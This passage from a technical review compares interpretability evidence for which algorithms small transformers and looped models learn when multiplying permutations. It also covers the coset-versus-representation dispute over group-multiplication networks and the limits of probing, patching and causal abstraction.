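Zhang and Li give an example from a related task. Their model had learned a two-valued feature, but a linear probe for it reached only 51.1% accuracy, barely above chance, because the model represented the feature as the product of two others, each of which a linear probe could read. A model may therefore compute parity separately even if a parity probe fails. The patching results are more convincing evidence that the associative models don't, because those results looked the same whether or not the two answers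 had the same parity.

### Which algorithm generalizes, and how to choose it

Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%. Accuracy on parity and on the state fell below this level at the same length in the associative models, but in the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate for longer sequences than the state did. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models, and they learned faster and reached a lower loss.

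The difference appears early in training. Associative models learn parity and state together, while parity-associative models learn parity for all 100 positions before they learn the state. When Li and colleagues lengthened the sequences in stages, all five of their GPT-2 models learned to multiply 25 permutations. The two that could then handle 50 without further training were associative, and the other three were parity-associative.

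Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not.

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by using an intermediate task. Models trained first to predict only the parity of a sequence, and then the full state for three objects, learned the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have tended toward the associative algorithm. Adding a separate loss that trained an early layer to encode parity had the same effect.

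To push models toward the associative algorithm, they generated documents whose "words" were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favored certain permutations. Models first trained to predict the next word in these documents always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result, while documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect. The statistical pattern in the documents therefore matters, though it is not clear why it discourages parity.

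For these comparisons, the researchers classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching results. The evidence for steering therefore depends on the link between a model's early behavior and the algorithm it later uses, which they had established on other runs.

### Looped models advance at a fixed speed

Looped models solve the same kind of task differently. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a hand-built model with a single repeated layer that can multiply n permutations in about log₂ n loops. The trained looped models of Zhang and colleagues instead advance a fixed number of positions per loop, which is about the speed they need to finish within the loops allowed in training. Across 23 models and an eightfold range of required speeds, the measured speed grew as the required speed to the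 power 0.98 ± 0.04.

To identify the algorithm, they recorded, for each position, the loop after which the model's output stopped changing. As sequences get longer, this number should stay constant for a parallel shortcut, grow with the logarithm of the length for the associative algorithm, and grow in proportion to the length for a sequential one. They first checked the measure on a model that received one new token per loop and so had to work sequentially, and it correctly gave one loop per position.

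Zhang and colleagues also used patching, because an output that settles in a given loop does not prove that the model finished its computation in that loop. They replaced the state at one position after a given loop and let the model continue. In both models they tested, the change never affected earlier positions. Among later positions, it damaged only those that the model had not yet solved. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the same speed as in the first measure.

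The steady advance also explains what happens when a model gets more loops. One group of models for permutations of four objects was trained with about eight loops for 32 permutations. Their average accuracy was 69% with eight loops and rose to 97% with sixteen, because the later positions had time to finish. It fell to 78% with 48 loops.

Common ways of comparing loops would have missed the algorithm. In a pilot on simpler tasks, Zhang and colleagues skipped one loop at a time, and no correct answer changed in any of the 50 models they could test this way, even though these models ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer sequences. The models had finished before their last loop, and skipping a loop makes no difference once the state has stopped changing. Measurements therefore have to cover the loops in which the state is still changing.

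Theoretical difficulty did not determine what these models could learn. Multiplying only the even permutations of five objects is as hard in theory as multiplying all 120, yet models learned it from scratch on 8 of 22 seeds under a schedule of one loop per permutation. With all 120, the smallest models had not learned to multiply two permutations after 40,000 steps. There are 14,400 such pairs, compared with 3,600 for the even permutations. A larger model trained on pairs before longer sequences succeeded on all ten seeds.

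Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeating the same weights makes models learn the sequential algorithm. They rely partly on earlier work that found parallel methods in ordinary transformers. Their own untied models did worse on long sequences with the same number of parameters, but that doesn't show that those models used the associative algorithm. Their training also differed from Li and colleagues' in more than looping. To cover 100 permutations in twelve layers at a steady rate, a model would have to process more than eight per layer, which makes joining blocks much more advantageous.

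### An attempt at one step per layer

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Brendan Long described an attempt to make an ordinary transformer use the sequential algorithm. The first task was a chain of assignments such as "a = +1; b = −a". The model learned it quickly, but it only had to count the minus signs, which is again the parity shortcut and can be done in one layer.

Long then switched to products of six symmetries of a triangle, which are equivalent to permutations of three objects. With a loss on every token, an eight-layer model solved the task, but the logit lens showed no running products in the intermediate layers. The answer was visible by layer 3, too early for six sequential steps. Long concluded that the model had memorized a table of all 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences.

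The associative algorithm is another possible explanation, since it also needs only three rounds for six permutations. It would form products that a search for running products would miss, such as the product of the third and fourth permutations. The result rules out one step per layer but does not show what the model did instead.

Several changes made the model more likely to learn the sequential algorithm. The most important was computing the loss only on the final answer, since the other tokens were mostly random inputs that the model could not predict. Long also gave longer products more weight and went back to computing the loss on every token once the model had learned the task. In one successful model, the successive products appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The second was barely detectable, with a probability of 26% against 17% by chance, and two steps shared layer 4, so even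 this model did not take exactly one step per layer.

A second test supported a mostly sequential algorithm. For each position, Long identified the last layer at which a sequential model would still need that position's product. Setting the vectors to zero after that layer left accuracy near 100%. Setting them to zero at that layer ruined the sequential model's accuracy at most positions, but not the accuracy of the model with no visible products. Models that shared weights between layers learned the algorithm more easily, though they too failed when trained with a loss on every token from the start. Success varied from seed to seed for every design.

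### Predictions before probes, and two tests that agree

Writing down the signatures in advance limits how freely a researcher can interpret a result. Someone who expects step-by-step tracking might take a rising curve from a state probe as confirmation. If the predictions are already written down, they have to check whether the curve rises linearly or exponentially, and the answer can count against the algorithm they favor. The list of signatures can still be incomplete, as it was for Long's first model. The search included a test for running products but no prediction for joined blocks, so it could not distinguish a tree of products from a memorized table.

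Li and colleagues' list of algorithms may also have been incomplete at first. They knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so they may well have added it after seeing their first results. If so, the initial match is weak evidence, because they would have designed the signature to fit those results. The later tests are stronger evidence, especially the split of the patching results by parity and the scores of the attention heads. Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient".

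Probing and patching together give stronger evidence than either alone because they have different weaknesses. A parity probe cannot show that the model uses parity, and a half-restored answer after patching doesn't show which half is missing. In the product task, both methods identified the same models as parity-associative. The evidence for the looped Depo models is weaker because patching did not confirm the forward walk that the probes found.

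## When the evidence fits more than one algorithm

Multiplying a long sequence of permutations involves repeatedly multiplying two permutations together. Two research teams trained the same small network on that single step, examined it thoroughly, and described different algorithms.

The network is much simpler than a transformer, with no attention and only one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. It takes two permutations of five objects and scores each of the 120 possible products. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, and replaces a negative sum with zero (an operation called ReLU). The output layer turns the results into scores. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one.

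### One product, two explanations

Take three objects in the order A B C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives

A B C → B A C → B C A.

The explanation that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed uses representation theory, which describes permutations as matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the product ab. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

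tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the simplest matrices, this counts the objects that are back in their original places after we apply both permutations and undo the candidate. For B C A, all three are back. For the three candidates that only swap two objects, one is back, and for the other two candidates, none. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score.

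Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explain the network in terms of subgroups, which are sets of permutations closed under multiplication. For example, the permutations that leave A in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, such as all permutations that send A to the last place.

Two neurons can test whether A ends up last. The first computes the place to which the left permutation moves A minus the place from which the right permutation fills the last place, then applies ReLU. Both places are 2 in the example, so the difference is 0. If the right permutation changed nothing, the difference would be 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU would also turn into 0. The network therefore needs the second neuron, which does the same calculation with the signs reversed. Both neurons output 0 only if A ends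 up last. Whenever either outputs a positive number, the output layer favors the candidates that do not put A last. Neurons for other objects and places rule out the remaining wrong answers.

In this example, we cannot tell from the output scores which explanation is right. The number of objects back in place equals the number that the candidate and the true product send to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets they share. We have to look at the neurons to choose between the explanations.

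### What each team found

In one network that Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores: the sign, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. Parity also came first in some of Li and colleagues' models. Of the 128 neurons, 7 were specific to the sign, 119 were specific to the standard representation, and 2 never fired.

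The team also recovered the product's matrices almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing the product's standard matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than guessing (about 4.8). Removing the matrices of the separate inputs had no effect.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron and subgroup, they summed the neuron's variance within each coset and divided the sum by its total variance. The ratio is zero if the neuron has a single value for each coset. For over 99.2% of neurons, at least one subgroup gave a ratio below 1, and for most of those it was below 0.000001. Removing the neurons with no ratio below 1 did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

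Stander and colleagues argue that a network using cosets would produce most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. A function that is constant on cosets contains only certain representations, so a network of coset neurons will appear to have selected a few representations. They found no matrix multiplication apart from the sign representation. They also found that neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while neurons for related subgroups had a correlation near zero, even though those subgroups often share a representation.

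The removal experiment by Chughtai and colleagues does not settle which algorithm the network uses. The standard matrix of the product also encodes where each object ends up, so removing that matrix would disable a coset network too.

### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues also changed their networks in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and the results matched their predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no useful subgroups, so the networks cannot use the coset algorithm. The table gives average accuracies over 128 runs of each kind.

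| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

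Every change had the same kind of effect in both columns. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially informative because the change reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. But the same change also reduced the loss on addition. Wu and colleagues explain that ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses cosets.

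The interventions could have refuted the coset account but did not. Their results are only weak evidence for it, because a network that uses a different algorithm passes the same tests.

### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found a structure that fits both sets of observations. With three objects, an example is the corners of an equilateral triangle, one for each object. Every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so we can write it as a 2 × 2 matrix. These matrices only rearrange the corners, and Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors with this property a ρ-set. With five objects, the matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

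Each neuron works with a pair of vectors from the set, and its input weights depend on where the permutations move those vectors along one fixed line. The neuron that tests whether A ends up last fits this description. Subtracting 2 from its place numbers 1, 2 and 3 doesn't change the difference it computes, and gives −1, 0 and 1, which can be the positions of a triangle's three corners along a line. When the neuron fires, it lowers the score of each candidate that moves A to the last place twice as much as it raises the score of each other candidate. Adding the outputs of nine such neurons, one for each combination of object and place, gives the correct answer a score of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 and the other three −1.

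Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have this form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, and much of their dispute was over two incomplete descriptions of the same weights. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU could multiply matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would not work.

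The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled the researchers. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of the network's accuracy. They built an idealized copy that followed the explanation exactly and calculated how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the others. They needed to do this for only one input because the copy treats all inputs symmetrically. They then calculated how much the differences between the real network and the copy could reduce that lead. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the copy and the differences can reduce the lead by at most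 3, the real network must also give the correct answer.

This proof took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half, although all the networks were fully accurate. Many of these failures occurred because the neurons used different lines or some pairs of vectors were missing. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence against the coset explanation, since their proof may have used overly cautious estimates.

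Later theory supports the part about representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training a similar network drives each neuron, with probability one, toward a single representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The three matrices that describe the neuron's left, right and output weights also become rank one, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem assumes that the network squares its sums instead of applying ReLU and trains on every possible pair. It does not cover cosets, so it does not show that the neurons' vectors form a ρ-set.

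### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction is the usual framework for testing whether a model runs an algorithm. Researchers map each variable in the algorithm to some part of the model's state, change that part, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Stander and colleagues took their interventions from this framework. The framework's results depend heavily on which maps the researchers allow.

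Suppose a Depo model answers the query "5 hops from A", and every prompt produces a slightly different vector at the probed token. A researcher could make one table that maps each vector to the node a forward walk should have reached, and another that maps each vector to the node a backward walk should have reached. Both tables would be perfectly accurate, whichever walk the model computed.

Interventions do not solve this problem if the map is unrestricted. To "change the current node to D", the researcher can choose any vector that makes the model give the answer the algorithm predicts after that change, and call it the vector for D. If there are enough such vectors, the test succeeds by construction.

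This argument depends on three conditions. The vectors must differ between prompts, the remaining layers must be able to produce every answer the algorithm predicts, and the map must be allowed to be as complicated as necessary. A model that solves Depo may well meet the first two conditions, and the researcher controls the third.

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear probe has too few parameters to store an arbitrary table of answers to thousands of questions. But the restriction can exclude the true algorithm, much as linear probes missed the color of the Othello discs.

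Testing the map on new permutations also helps, because a lookup table has no entries for them. But a powerful nonlinear map that follows the arrows itself would pass this test too. Applying the same kind of map to an untrained model helps detect this.

A stricter approach is to penalize an explanation for the complexity of the map it needs. Wu and colleagues criticize causal interventions for lacking a measure of simplicity. Their proofs provide one, because an explanation has to make the proof shorter than checking every input. Such proofs are much harder to produce for a transformer. For Depo, a reasonable minimum seems to be to use linear maps, test on new permutations and run a control on an untrained model.

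### The same permutation in another notation

A model may also learn different algorithms for different ways of writing its input. For example, the list 2 4 1 5 3 means that 1 goes to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3. We can write the same permutation as the cycle 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 → 3 → 1. The permutation's longest increasing subsequence (2, 4, 5) has length three, which is easy to see in the list, but the cycle puts the numbers in a different order.

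In *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026) trained small transformers on several notations for the same permutations. They compared the models by using linear probes, switching off attention heads, and measuring how similar the models' internal states were. Models that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence converged on similar internal computations whatever the notation. Results for other properties varied more, and some models learned an algorithm specific to their notation.

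Accuracy may not reveal such differences. *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations* reports that performance on a given notation can depend strongly on the number of training examples and the type of model. But with enough examples, models learned most tasks in any notation.

Even a single model can treat notations differently. *PermuFormer* keeps features specific to the notation for some tasks and discards them for others. Permutations that are close together in its internal representation under one notation tend to be close together under another, but the overall arrangement can differ substantially.

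Depo's versions also differ in how they format permutations, for example with or without separators. So a finding about how a model processes the sixteen-node lists may not apply to Allen-Zhu's models, even though the task is the same.

### A looped model with 3.5 billion parameters

In 2025, Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a chain of intermediate results in the iterations of Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model trained on general text. Huginn-3.5B has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest Depo model of Sesodia and colleagues.

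Sesodia and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how Lu and colleagues read the model's states. They used the logit lens and Huginn's own final layers, but no trained probes. In the small Depo models, the lens often missed intermediate nodes that probes could read, so Huginn could also represent a chain in a form that the lens misses.

Training may be another reason. Huginn's training used a new random number of iterations at each step and sent the error signal back through only the last eight. Each Depo model trained with a fixed number of iterations, so it could adapt its pace to that number. Unlike ordinary text, Depo also has a correct node at every step and trains the model on every number of hops. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that a staircase would form without these conditions.

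Huginn may have a chain that the lens misses, or its training may have kept it from learning one. Training with a random number of iterations seems unlikely to prevent a chain by itself, because Massoli and colleagues found intermediate entities in the expected order in a looped model trained that way. But their model was small and its task had clear steps, so the lack of such steps in ordinary text could still matter.

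Fitting linear probes to Huginn on a task with known intermediate answers would help separate the explanations. If the probes found the chain of intermediate answers, that would mean the lens had missed it. If they did not, the case for a real difference between Huginn and the small models would be stronger. For now, the Huginn result does not refute the staircase in small models, and the staircase is little evidence about what large models do.

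### Five questions about a claimed algorithm

These cases suggest five questions to ask when someone claims that a model runs a particular algorithm. The table applies them to the strategies in Allen-Zhu's remark.

| Question | Positional parsing | Preprocessing before the first query |
|---|---|---|
| What else could produce the same answers? | Using distances between tokens without marking each name | Following the arrows only after the query arrives |
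| Would a model without the algorithm pass the same test? | Possibly, if the probe reads odd and even token places instead of roles | Possibly, if the probe guesses successors by elimination or finds facts that the model never uses |
| Does changing the state change the answer as predicted? | No published test | No published test |
| Does the result hold for other seeds and input formats? | Unknown | Unknown |
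| How much of the model's behavior does it explain? | Unknown, because the remark gives no accuracy figures | Unknown, for the same reason |

The second question would have been the most useful one in the dispute over cosets. The tests with names of different lengths and with edges that have not yet appeared address that question for Allen-Zhu's two strategies.

Allen-Zhu also describes positional parsing more precisely than preprocessing. Positional parsing implies a definite prediction about each name in the list, but "preprocessing" is so broad that almost any fact a probe finds before the query could seem to confirm it. To test it, a researcher would first have to specify which facts the model should compute and at which tokens.
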